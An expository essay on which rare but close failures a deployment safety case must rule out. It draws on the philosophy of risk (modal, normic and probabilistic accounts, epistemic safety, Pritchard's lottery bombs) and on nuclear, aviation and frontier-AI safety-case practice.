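# Which rare but close failures a deployment safety case must rule out

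## Safety cases, rare failures and close failures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, defence software and self-driving cars, and AI developers have begun writing them too. A safety case usually informs a single decision, such as whether to license a reactor or release a product.

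Some failures that a safety case has to address are very improbable yet close, meaning that conditions would have to change only slightly for them to happen. For example, a control program that crashes only if two signals arrive within the same microsecond may run for decades without trouble, although on any given day a tiny shift in timing would have crashed it. Engineers, regulators, courts and philosophers disagree about whether a safety case must rule out such a failure or only show that it is rare.

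### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the conditions the system must meet to count as safe enough. The arguments are the reasons why the evidence (test results, analyses, expert judgments) is enough to show that the system meets these conditions. The scope is the operating setting in which the case holds: who can use the system, how, and with what safeguards.

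Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model only to illustrate the form, and do not vouch for its adequacy. The objective is that the model has a chance of less than 10⁻⁷ per year, one in ten million, of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from evaluations and the reports of outside testers. The scope covers access through an online interface for anyone with a free account, and allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and tools that people build around the model. If improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

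The developer or operator writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides. In Britain's nuclear industry, the reviewers include specialist inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's licence conditions mostly set goals, so the operator must work out how to meet them and justify its approach. In its principles, ONR asks for a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence", as quoted in *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*.

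Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to ask whether a product followed set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without ever assessing the safety of the whole system. A safety case has to argue that the whole system is safe, and the reader starts by presuming that it is unsafe. Some critics think this method creates false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) address a related worry, that a reviewer of a well-built argument may not notice what it leaves out. They want a third party to write a "risk case" against the system, for the decision-maker to read alongside the safety case. The idea goes back to Charles Haddon-Cave's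 inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

Even a perfect pair of documents would not exclude every conceivable failure, partly because of physics. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *Knowledge and Objective Chance* that if the world is indeterministic, almost any claim about the future has some chance of being false. On natural readings of quantum mechanics, a dropped marble has a non-zero chance of tunnelling through the whole house and landing on the ground underneath, leaving the floors intact, and inspecting the floors could not reduce that chance to zero.

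The more practical obstacle is that people can't argue against a failure until they have thought of it or come across it. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team (testers who play the attacker) is unlikely to consider every strategy that could lead to disaster, and that a rare input may appear in use without ever having appeared in testing. Assurance engineers call a doubt that would undermine some step of the argument a defeater, and there is no obvious limit to the number of conceivable defeaters. A rule that required a safety case to exclude all of them would forbid every deployment, so a workable rule has to separate the failures that the case must exclude from those it need not.

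### Rare and close

Failures are usually sorted by probability. A failure is rare if its probability is low per hour, flight, query or year. The unit matters, since a failure that is rare per flight may be common per year across a large fleet. Closeness is separate from probability. A possibility is close if little about the world would have to be different for it to happen, and remote if a lot would. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard writes of easy and hard possibilities in The Philosophers' Magazine, and his examples fill three of the four cells below.

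| | Close | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A worn-out old car breaks down | At least one marble, out of an astronomical number that people drop, tunnels through the floor (disputed) |
| Rare | A given ticket wins the lottery | An unathletic person wins the Olympic 100 metres |

An old car is likely to break down, and the breakdown is close because only one worn part has to fail. An unathletic philosopher is unlikely to win an Olympic sprint, and the win is remote because a series of unlikely events would have to happen first. Most possibilities fit one of these two patterns, so it is easy to confuse probability with closeness.

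A lottery win shows that an improbable event can still be close. A ticket at odds of a million to one wins if a few coloured balls settle in a slightly different arrangement. In a fair lottery with n tickets, the probability of a win is 1/n, and *Three conceptions of risk* points out that adding tickets to the draw lowers this probability without making a win any less close. Britain's national lottery once advertised with the slogan "It could be you!" Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk virtue epistemology*, takes "could" to mean that a win is close, because at such odds it would be absurd to read it as a claim about probability. People who buy tickets do not bet at similar odds on North Korea winning the football World Cup. Pritchard has gone on to build a theory of risk, the modal account, on closeness.

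Not every lottery is like this, though. *Safety, lotteries and failures of the imagination* describes an "Intergalactic Lottery" whose selection process could have produced a different result only in a world extremely unlike the actual one. How close a failure is depends on the mechanism that would produce it, so an engineer cannot determine its closeness from the failure rate alone.

Philosophers make closeness more exact by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by their similarity to the actual world. The nearest worlds represent what could easily have happened. *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief* (Whiting, 2018) summarises David Lewis's proposal for ranking them. The most important criterion is avoiding widespread violations of the laws of nature, followed by keeping large regions of the world as they are, and then avoiding small,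 local violations. A world can rank as close on these criteria without resembling the actual one overall. Suppose that a president has a finger on the button that would start a nuclear war. The world in which the president presses it is in ruins, but it may still be close, because the press and its consequences involve no widespread violation of the laws of nature. The size of a catastrophe therefore does not show how distant it is.

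The ranking orders worlds by closeness, but it has no unit of distance and no agreed cutoff for which worlds count as close. Whiting suggests that context may settle the cutoff. The lack of a scale is a weakness compared with probability, and it will matter to anyone who wants to write closeness into a rule.

It is hard to find an example for the remaining cell of the table, common and remote, though a large enough set of marbles seems to be one. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio find it natural to suppose that whatever has a high chance of happening could easily happen, which would leave the cell empty. For example, a washing machine that will very probably break down could easily break down. But ordinary people know that a marble in mid-air will land on the floor, so it seems that tunnelling must be remote for each marble. If no individual marble tunnels in any close world, then no close world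 contains a tunnelling, however many marbles there are. Yet if each marble has the same small probability p of tunnelling, independently of the rest, the chance that all n of them land is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With enough marbles, it is therefore almost certain that at least one will tunnel, even though that outcome is remote.

Either the principle is false or one does not know where one's marble will land. *Probability and Danger* (Williamson, 2009) holds that safety from error depends on what happens in close worlds, not on probabilities, and accepts that in extreme cases people know things that are objectively improbable. On that view, at least one case falls in the cell.

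In a heavily used system, a failure with a one in ten million chance per use has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in ten million independent uses. If the failure is not close on any single use, a rule based only on closeness would miss this accumulated risk. Whatever role closeness has in a safety case, it cannot replace calculating the probability of failure across all uses.

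### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Closeness also matters to readers of a safety case, because philosophers use it to explain when a true belief falls short of knowledge. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock at noon, sees that it reads noon, and believes it. The clock stopped twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has good reason for it, but looking a few minutes earlier or later would have produced a false belief in the same way. Most philosophers conclude that the person does not know the time.

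Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each proposed a condition on knowledge that rules out this kind of luck. A person knows a proposition only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. In terms of possible worlds, a person knows p on a certain basis only if p is true in every close world where they believe p on that basis. A belief that meets this condition has epistemic safety, which is a property of beliefs, not of machines.

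*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out how the three philosophers word the condition differently. Sosa's version is that if the person were to believe p, p would be true. Williamson's is that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, and he denies that anyone can settle which cases are similar without relying on judgments about knowledge. Both versions allow no error in close worlds. Pritchard's more lenient version requires the belief to be true in all of the very closest worlds and in most of the others nearby.

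*In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) uses two lottery players, Lottie and Luttie, as a test case. Each holds a ticket with million-to-one odds. The draw has taken place and both tickets have lost. Lottie has not heard the result but concludes from the odds that she has lost. Luttie does not know the odds but concludes the same after reading the winning number in a reliable newspaper. Most people judge that Luttie knows she lost and that Lottie does not.

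Probability cannot explain the difference. Newspapers check lottery results carefully, but a misprint is surely more likely than one in a million, so Lottie has the stronger evidence if strength means probability. The epistemic safety condition gives the intuitive verdict. Lottie's error is very close, because if the balls had fallen a little differently, her ticket would have won and she would still have concluded from the same odds that she had lost. A world in which Luttie's ticket won is just as close, but there the newspaper prints her number and she learns that she has won. She would be wrong only if someone entered the number incorrectly and several conscientious copy-editors all missed it.

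Not everyone accepts this. One slip of a finger on a keyboard also looks like a small change, so the case for calling a misprint remote rests on the checks that come after the slip. If the newspaper had one tired typist and no editors, Luttie would be hardly better off than Lottie. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues more broadly that a condition strict enough to disqualify Lottie will also disqualify much ordinary knowledge about the unobserved, and that Pritchard's attempt to avoid this result fails.

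The example behind that dispute resembles an engineering problem. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment block and believes, a few moments later, that it has reached the basement. The chute has never failed, and a maintenance firm services it regularly. Ernie seems to know where his rubbish is, although he would believe the same thing if the bag had snagged. Now suppose the shaft has a flaw on which every bag very nearly catches, though none has yet. Pritchard says that Ernie no longer knows, because error is now as close a possibility for him as for Lottie. The delivery record is the same in both versions. A long run without failures is therefore good evidence of a low failure rate, but it does not by itself show that failure is remote, which requires inspecting the shaft.

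The condition must mention the basis of a belief, because otherwise it would wrongly rule out some knowledge. Suppose Luttie nearly left the newspaper on its stand and trusted a horoscope instead. In some close worlds, then, the horoscope misleads her. Those worlds don't affect whether she knows the result from the newspaper, because only worlds in which she relies on the newspaper count.

Holding the basis fixed also reveals bad methods that reach secure truths by luck. If someone settles sums by tossing a coin and comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, that belief is true in every world, but the same coin could easily have led them to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Pritchard therefore counts every false belief that the same basis would have produced in close worlds, whatever the belief is about.

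How finely to describe the basis of a belief remains an open problem. "Looking" covers both a glance at a pencil on the desk and a squint at a blur across the room, and a reviewer who relies on "testing" faces the same problem. The level of detail matters because hardly any belief is epistemically safe if its basis is described broadly enough, while nearly every true belief is safe if the description is very narrow.

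### The system and its reviewer

A safety case addresses both whether the system would fail if conditions were slightly different and whether the reviewer's belief that the system is safe could easily have been false. These questions are easy to confuse. To answer the first, an engineer holds the system fixed and varies its conditions, for example by considering a hotter day, a heavier load or a late signal. Answering the second means holding fixed the basis for the belief, such as a test report, and varying everything else, including which system the report describes.

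A system can be safe even when the belief that it is safe is not epistemically safe, meaning that the belief could easily have been false. Suppose an inspector has to approve one steel pressure vessel from a delivery of twenty, several of which are cracked. The inspector pressurizes the vessel, shuts the valve and watches a gauge for any loss of pressure. The needle does not move, so the inspector approves the vessel. The vessel has thick, flawless walls and would hold at twice its working pressure, so no small change in conditions would burst it. But the gauge was stuck, so the needle would not have moved for a cracked vessel either, and the inspector could easily have picked one. The inspector's belief that the vessel is safe is true but not epistemically safe, like a true belief about the time that comes from a stopped clock.

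The inspector fails in this example only if mistakes about other vessels count. The inspector passes on Sosa's wording, because this vessel is sound in every close world, so the belief about it is true in all of them. Pritchard's and Williamson's versions also count the false beliefs that the same gauge would have produced about the cracked vessels, so the inspector fails. Their standard is better for reviewing safety cases, because a regulator relies on an inspection method across many systems and not on one good result.

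A second layer of review does not automatically repair the first. Whiting observes that epistemic safety does not iterate, so a belief can be safe even when the further belief that it is safe is not. A belief can be true in all nearby cases but false in cases near those. Suppose an inspector is given a working gauge from a drawer in which all the others have stuck. The inspector's belief about the vessel is safe. An auditor who simply assumes that the gauge works is also right, but could easily have been wrong.

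What the reviewer has to believe depends on how the safety case words its objective. Lottie does not know that her ticket lost, but she may know that its chance of winning was one in a million. Similarly, a reviewer could know that the probability of a disaster is below 10⁻⁷ per year without being in a position to know that the disaster will not happen. Both kinds of claim appear in practice, sometimes in the same document. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case by a threshold, for example a probability of catastrophe below 0.1 per cent over the period of deployment. They also ask developers to break "no catastrophe" down into concrete outcomes, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's server, and then to argue that these will not occur. Odds alone can support the threshold claim, but if the lottery verdict is right, they cannot give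 anyone knowledge that the outcomes will not occur.

A claim about probability has a weak point too. Ord (2010) and colleagues note that an expert's figure is really the probability of harm on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the sums. The full probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm, if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

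Suppose a safety case puts the chance of harm at 10⁻⁸ per year, below a limit of 10⁻⁷. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of harm if it is, the total is about 10⁻⁶ per year. That is ten times the limit, and about 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

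## A bomb wired to a lottery draw, and two measures of risk

Adding up the chances of harm in this way treats risk as a matter of probability, as most engineers and regulators do. On this probabilistic account, one bad outcome is riskier than another if it is more probable given the available evidence. Risk managers often multiply probability by severity, but this doesn't change how two equally bad outcomes rank. Pritchard thinks two outcomes can be equally bad and equally probable and still differ in risk.

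### Two bombs at the same odds

In *Risk* (2015), Pritchard argues from two imaginary cases. In both, an evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it before it is due to go off. The first bomb will explode only if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw. The lottery picks six balls from 49, so the chance of an explosion is 1 in 13,983,816.

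The second bomb will explode only if three things happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs (two kilometres). Accrington Stanley, the worst football team left in the FA Cup, must beat Manchester United, the best, by at least ten goals. The Queen must spontaneously speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of all three happening are also fourteen million to one.

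He judges the first bomb far riskier because it would explode if just a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas a great deal about the world would have to change for the second to explode. If he is right, risk cannot be the same as probability.

In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) described the two cases to 105 people in Britain and asked them to imagine living near the bomb. Fifty-five preferred the second bomb, 17 preferred the first and 33 had no preference. Yet most participants judged the two bombs equally risky, and only about a third agreed with Pritchard that the first was riskier. Among those who preferred the second bomb, 38 per cent rated the risks as equal.

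People may prefer the second bomb for other reasons. Six numbers in a draw are easier to imagine than a ten-goal win by Accrington Stanley, and psychologists have found that people tend to overrate the probability of things they can easily imagine. Some people may also not believe the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a similar football upset, and three independent events at those odds would coincide about once in 125 billion trials. Anyone who assumes longer odds than those stated has an ordinary probabilistic reason to prefer the second bomb. The survey suggests that Pritchard's intuition is too weak to support a theory of risk without further argument, though it does not refute him.

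### Risk as closeness

On Pritchard's modal account, the risk of an outcome depends on how close it is. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, gives two definitions:

- **Modal risk.** An undesirable outcome is risky if and only if it happens in some close possible world.
- **Comparative modal risk.** One outcome is riskier than another if and only if the closest world where the first happens is closer to the actual world than any world where the second happens.

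The first definition mirrors the epistemic safety condition, which requires that a belief not be false in any close world. The second uses only the closest world in which the outcome happens, so it makes no difference whether a failure happens in one world at that distance or in a million. Several objections to the account start from this feature.

Pritchard considers a nuclear plant with one safety system, which very rarely fails, and no backup. He compares a disaster at this plant to a lottery win, since it is improbable but only one thing has to go wrong. If the operator adds a second system that starts when the first one fails, a disaster becomes more remote as well as less likely. Pritchard concluded in 2022 that operators must do more than make a disaster unlikely, because it may still be close.

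Someone who equates risk with probability can also recommend the second system. An engineer who estimates that the first system will fail once in a million years may be wrong, and a backup limits the damage if so. To show that closeness matters in its own right, Pritchard needs a case in which the odds are beyond doubt and only closeness varies. He designed the bombs for this purpose, but most people in the survey saw no difference in risk between them.

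A puzzle about evidence gives the modal account better support. *A unified theory of risk* (Hirvelä and Paterson, 2024) describes it with two bus accidents. In the first, nobody saw which company's bus hit a pedestrian, but the Blue Bus Company runs 75 per cent of the buses on that street. In the second, all companies have an equal share of the traffic, and the pedestrian testifies that the bus was a Blue Bus; such testimony is 75 per cent reliable. The probability that a Blue Bus caused the accident is the same in both cases, but many people think that a court may hold the company liable only in the second. According to Pritchard, this is because a wrong verdict is close when it rests on market share, since another company's bus could easily have been there, and more remote when it rests on good testimony. A reviewer who knows only the failure rate of a whole fleet is in a similar position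 to the court in the first case.

### The asbestos wall

On the modal account, whatever actually happens had the highest possible risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. Ebert and colleagues object that this makes the account useless for decisions. In their example, someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s West Australian house wonders about the risk that the wall contains asbestos. The modal risk is maximal if the wall contains asbestos and lower if it does not. The person therefore cannot judge the risk to be low without taking a view on whether the wall contains asbestos, which is what they wanted help with.

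O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, add a neighbour who is about to drill into a similar wall and has the same evidence. If only one of the two walls contains asbestos, then on the modal account one neighbour faces a higher risk, although both ought to take the same precautions.

Pritchard replies that his critics have confused the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. The actual risk depends on all the facts, including those nobody knows, while a reasonable assessment depends on the information someone has. The driller can rank possible worlds by their similarity to the world as the available information describes it, and use that ranking to judge how close the possibility of asbestos is. An assessment based on poor information may differ from the actual risk, but Pritchard points out that people can be reasonably mistaken about any objective feature of the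 world.

Martin Smith, one of the three critics, answers this in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023). Telling the driller to go ahead as long as no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos would be sound advice, but no help. The driller cannot know that all the walls are clean without knowing that this one is, and a driller who knows that has no reason to care about the others. Smith argues that "drill if the modal risk is low" is no better, because a low modal risk means that there is no asbestos in any close world, including the actual one.

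The argument is convincing for a single act such as drilling a hole, but less so for a system that will run for years. A reviewer who knew that a reactor would get through today without an accident would still want to know how close it would come to one, because tomorrow's conditions will be slightly different. But the argument applies again when the reviewer has to approve the whole deployment. If a low modal risk means that the system will not fail at any point in its service life, the reviewer cannot call the risk low without having already concluded that the system will not fail.

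Smith instead treats risk as a relation between an outcome and a body of evidence. If two people have bet on heads and only one has seen the coin land heads, the other can still truly say that the risk of tails is high relative to what they know. Smith allows that facts outside anyone's evidence sometimes count too. If the coin has two heads and neither person knows it, then in a sense the risk of tails was never high. But he does not count the outcome itself, since low-risk events sometimes happen. On this view, a hidden crack in a pressure vessel can make "the risk is low" false, but a later accident alone cannot.

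Grossi, by contrast, argues that all truths are maximally risky. One argument starts from how people ordinarily talk about safety. If someone gets shot, they were not safe from being shot. If being safe from an event means there was no risk of it, then there was a risk of everything that happened. Critics who want to judge risk independently of what actually happened would have to judge safety that way too, which sounds wrong.

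Another argument uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something else did. In the example, nuclear waste lies under John's garden, and anyone who lived in the house for more than a month would die of radiation poisoning. John has lived there longer than that, so he is clearly at high risk of dying, whatever his evidence suggests. Nothing else threatens him, so there must be a high risk that the waste is there. Grossi's general rule is that if A happens, and B would happen if A did, then the risk of B is high. A and B can be the same event, and any event would happen if it happened, so the rule makes every actual event a high risk. Under a further rule, two outcomes have the same risk if each would happen if the other did, which makes all these risks equal.

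The garden example is less decisive than it seems, because the reader knows about the waste and John does not. Relative to the reader's evidence, John's risk of dying is high on the probabilistic account too. Grossi does not want to abandon that account, and suggests that people find the result implausible because they usually have probability or evidence in mind when they talk about risk. The result may be useful to accident investigators, who already know what happened, but it does not help a reviewer who has to decide beforehand.

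### What a bigger lottery changes

The modal account would pose a problem even for a reviewer who knew exactly how close every failure was. Pritchard imagines a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner dies gruesomely. He considers every player to be at high risk, since any ticket could easily be drawn. Grossi accepts the implication that each player's risk is the same however many tickets there are.

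This is very hard to accept. Anyone choosing between a draw with a thousand tickets and one with a billion would choose the larger, where their chance of dying is a million times smaller. But one person dies in either draw, so an official who counted only deaths per draw might see no difference.

Ebert and colleagues remove that complication with a third bomb, wired to a lottery that picks six balls from 99 instead of 49. The odds against an explosion rise to about 1.1 billion to one, so people in the area are about eighty times less likely to be blown up than with the first bomb. But the explosion is just as close, because six balls still have to fall in a particular way. They also consider a version that picks only five balls from the 99. The odds against an explosion would then be about 72 million to one, still much longer than for the first bomb. Yet the modal account would arguably rank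 this bomb as riskier than the first, since fewer balls have to fall into place.

An engineer can make a component's failure less probable without making it less close, as the larger lottery does with the bomb's explosion. Suppose a manufacturer improves a valve so that it sticks once in a billion uses instead of once in a thousand, but it still sticks in the same way and from equally small causes. The modal risk has not changed, so a regulator who measured risk only by closeness would give the manufacturer no credit for preventing nearly all of the accidents.

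A dice example in Hirvelä's *Metaphysics of risk and luck* (2024) shows the same insensitivity. One player loses five euros if a 20-sided die lands on 2, and another loses five euros if it lands on anything above 1. The second player is obviously at greater risk. But if the die lands on 1, the closest world in which the second player loses is no closer than the closest world in which the first does, so their modal risks are equal. On this account, small risks cannot add up to a larger one. Hirvelä also describes a lottery in which Yen holds 999,999 of the million tickets and Triss holds one. If Triss wins, the modal account implies that Yen had been at greater risk of losing than Triss.

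An example in Smith (2026), *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, gives some reason to ignore the size of the lottery. In a huge pile of revolvers, one gun has a single bullet in one chamber and the rest are empty. Someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. This is reckless, and adding more empty guns to the pile does not seem to excuse it, even if the chance of a death falls to the chance of one on an ordinary car journey. A natural explanation is that the victim is at high risk however large the pile is.

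But one can condemn the shooter without accepting this explanation, because the shooter puts other people at risk for no good reason, while a driver does so to get somewhere. The victim would choose the largest pile if allowed to, so the size of the pile matters to the victim's risk, even if it matters much less to the shooter's guilt.

### Risk as abnormality

Ebert and colleagues propose another account, the normic account, which keeps Pritchard's verdict on the first two bombs. It holds that the risk of an outcome depends on how normal the outcome would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A car's failure to start is abnormal because there has to be some reason for it, such as a flat battery. A lottery draw of 14, 6, 32, 20, 12 and 41 needs no special explanation, although that result is far rarer than a flat battery.

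On the normic account, we compare two risks by finding, for each outcome, the most normal world in which the evidence holds and that outcome happens. The outcome with the more normal world is the riskier one. The first bomb is riskier than the second because a ten-goal win by Accrington Stanley would need explaining and a set of lottery numbers would not. The account also avoids the asbestos objection, because many abnormal events happen in the actual world, so an outcome can happen without having been a high risk. But the third bomb is as much of a problem here as it was for Pritchard, since a draw from 99 balls needs no more explanation than a draw from 49.

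Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, uses abnormality to decide which possibilities a decision-maker may ignore. Most rules of this kind use a very low probability threshold instead. To show the difference between normal and frequent, Smith gives the example of a bus ride home that would not normally take more than twenty minutes (quoted in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*). For the ride to take longer, the bus would have to break down, run out of petrol or get stuck in traffic.

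If this became a rule for safety cases, a developer could leave out any failure that is abnormal enough. The rule would be safe only if the threshold lay far beyond a single breakdown, because buses break down all the time even though almost every mechanical failure calls for an explanation. The developer cannot work out how far beyond by counting explanations.

Hirvelä and Paterson give an example in which the normic account goes wrong even for an event that is certain to happen. Dry spaghetti bent from both ends breaks into three or more pieces instead of two, which puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone who has broken many strands knows that the next one will do the same, but cannot explain why without the physics. The normic account therefore counts the risk of three or more pieces as low, even though the person knows it will happen. Hirvelä and Paterson grant that this counts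 only against versions of the account that define normality by the need for explanation. Those versions could make the same mistake about a workshop fault that recurs every week for reasons nobody has found.

They also object that one highly normal world is enough to make an outcome maximally risky. It is perfectly normal for a coin to land heads and perfectly normal for it to land tails, so both outcomes have maximal risk. Smith answers by extending the scale. Imagine the possible worlds in nested spheres, with the most normal worlds in the innermost sphere. The new measure is

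normic risk of an outcome = number of spheres throughout which it happens − number of spheres throughout which it does not happen

Someone who wakes up with the curtains closed has no idea whether it is raining. Rain and dry weather are equally normal, so the normic risk of rain is 0, the middle of the scale. If they then hear drops on the window and find a soaked umbrella by the door, dry weather would need an explanation, so the normic risk of rain becomes positive.

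The first bomb also scores 0 on this scale, because some of the most normal worlds contain an explosion and others do not. Smith argues that when many people could die, even a middling risk is very high, just as a probability of 0.5 would be. But a bomb wired to a coin toss would also score 0, so a reviewer who relied on this measure would have to treat a one in two chance of an explosion like a one in a billion chance.

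### Counting the worlds as well as ranking them

Hirvelä and Paterson think that each of these accounts leaves something out. In their unified theory, the risk of an outcome depends both on how many possible worlds it happens in and on how close those worlds are. They give every world w a similarity score s(w), which is 1 for the actual world and lower for the others. The risk of an outcome p is then its share of the total:

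R(p) = (sum of s(w) over the worlds where p happens) ÷ (sum of s(w) over all worlds)

In their example, five worlds have scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. A failure in only one of the 0.7 worlds has a risk of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. A failure in both of the two most distant worlds has a risk of 0.6/3, or 0.2, so one close world can outweigh two distant ones. But a failure in both 0.7 worlds has a risk of about 0.47, so risks add up as they should. An event that actually happens is no longer maximally risky, and the third bomb is less risky than the first.

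Smith objects that the unified theory is very similar to the probabilistic account and may share its faults. A fair lottery with n tickets illustrates the similarity. Suppose the world with the actual result has a score of 1 and every other result has a score of 0.9. The risk that a given losing ticket would win is then 0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9(n − 1)). For a thousand tickets this is 0.0009999, almost exactly the ticket's probability of winning, 0.001. The victim's risk in the revolver case would also shrink towards zero as the pile grew. Smith concludes that anyone who finds this unacceptable in the probabilistic account should reject the unified theory too, and that anyone else has no reason to give up the probabilistic account.

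Hirvelä and Paterson anticipate part of this objection. They agree that their risk scores obey the axioms of probability, but they add a requirement, not found in those axioms, that closer worlds get higher scores. One could see this as a rule for choosing probabilities before seeing any evidence. The rule would be useful if someone could measure similarity, but nobody has a procedure for telling a score of 0.7 from one of 0.5.

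It is also unclear why closeness should change the odds when they are already known. Suppose scientists hid fourteen million bombs of each of Pritchard's two kinds, each with its own independent trigger and the odds he stipulates. On average, one bomb of each kind would explode. A government that spent more on finding the lottery bombs, because an explosion was closer, would save no more lives per bomb found. This is a serious problem for any attempt to use closeness instead of probability to decide how much to spend on prevention. Closeness could still be a clue to the odds where nobody knows them, or a sign of how easily a small change in conditions could make the odds worse.

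### One kind of risk or several

Several of these philosophers conclude that there is more than one legitimate notion of risk. Ebert and colleagues accept the probabilistic and normic notions but reject the modal one. Grossi accepts the probabilistic and modal notions. A pluralist can say that the third bomb is less risky than the first in one sense and equally risky in another, without having to explain away either judgment.

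O'Sullivan and Mace argue that people need the concept of risk to help them make decisions that reduce harm when they are uncertain. They test the three accounts on a healthy-looking woman who is considering a marathon but worries about sudden cardiac death, which is usually caused by an undetected heart condition. On the modal account, her risk is high if she has such a condition and low if she does not, but she cannot tell which. Probability is more helpful. A medical review found between 0.6 and 1.9 such deaths per 100,000 runners. But risk varies between groups. Another study found a cardiac arrest rate of 0.90 per 100,000 for men and 0.16 for women, and she would have to work out a figure for people with her own age, fitness and medical history. O'Sullivan and Mace argue that this is too difficult to be what people ordinarily do when they think about risk.

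O'Sullivan and Mace's argument carries less weight for a safety case, whose writers may have months, statisticians and far more data than a runner has. They hold that the concept of risk has a core, the form it takes in typical decisions, and takes other forms in less typical contexts. The modal notion is most useful in the theory of knowledge, where an objective ordering of worlds is an advantage.

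Hirvelä and Paterson object that pluralism does not tell people which notion of risk to use for a given event, or how to calculate the risk of a complex event when they have measured one part by probability and another by normality. Ebert and colleagues defer the first question, and O'Sullivan and Mace try to answer it by appealing to context. The second is a practical problem for anyone who writes a safety case, because an engineer can multiply the probabilities of two independent failures but cannot multiply a probability by a degree of abnormality.

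### Four readings of closeness

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "close", which philosophers explain in at least four ways. Some explain it as similarity to the actual world. Others bring in chance, and Di Yang argues that modal accounts of luck, which use the same notion of closeness, reduce to probability. Ebert and colleagues replace closeness with normality. Pritchard often speaks of what could easily have happened, which draws attention to whatever stood in the way of an event.

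These readings often agree, but not always. O'Sullivan and Mace give the example of someone whose partner left the office on time to catch a reliable train. The normic risk that the partner missed it is low, because that would be abnormal, but if the partner did in fact miss it, the modal risk is maximal. Conversely, a lactose-intolerant person who has eaten a cheese sandwich has a high normic risk of stomach ache, but a low modal risk if the cheese was vegan without their knowing it.

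The four readings also give different results for the control program that crashes when two signals arrive within a microsecond of each other. Suppose each signal arrives once a day, at a random moment within the same ten-second window. The chance of a crash is then about one in five million per day. Now suppose an engineer adds a delay circuit that holds back the second signal until at least a second after the first. The table shows how a crash ranks under each reading on a day when none happens.

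| Reading | What it asks | Without the delay circuit | With the delay circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How different would the world have to be? | Close: one signal arrives a few seconds earlier or later | Still fairly close: one small part also fails |
| Chance | How probable was a crash? | Remote: one in five million per day | More remote |
| Normality | Would a crash need a special explanation, given the evidence? | No, for someone who knows about the flaw; yes, for someone who has seen only years of clean logs | Yes, because the circuit must have failed |
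| Easy possibility | Did anything stand in the way? | Close: nothing kept the signals apart | More remote: the circuit had to fail first |

A standard that told developers to rule out close failures would therefore have to define closeness. If it meant easy possibility, the developer would have to deal with the flaw, and installing the delay circuit would count as doing so. If it meant similarity, the developer might install the circuit and still have a close failure to rule out. If it meant chance, a crash rate of one in five million per day might already be low enough. If it meant normality, a developer who had never discovered the flaw could leave the crash out of the safety case, because nothing in the logs would make a crash seem normal.

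## The aircraft rule against single catastrophic failures

Certification rules for large aircraft avoid much of this trouble by counting faults. Under section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, a failure that would kill several people must be extremely improbable and must take more than one fault to cause. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has nearly the same rule. Before certification, the manufacturer must submit a system safety assessment showing that the design meets both requirements. This assessment serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

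The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to comply in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance without the force of law. The circular sorts failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and sets a lower acceptable probability for worse effects.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | FAA's term |
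|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | Probable |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Remote |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ | Extremely remote |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | Extremely improbable |

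"Remote" is the name of a range of probabilities here, and has nothing to do with distance between possible worlds.

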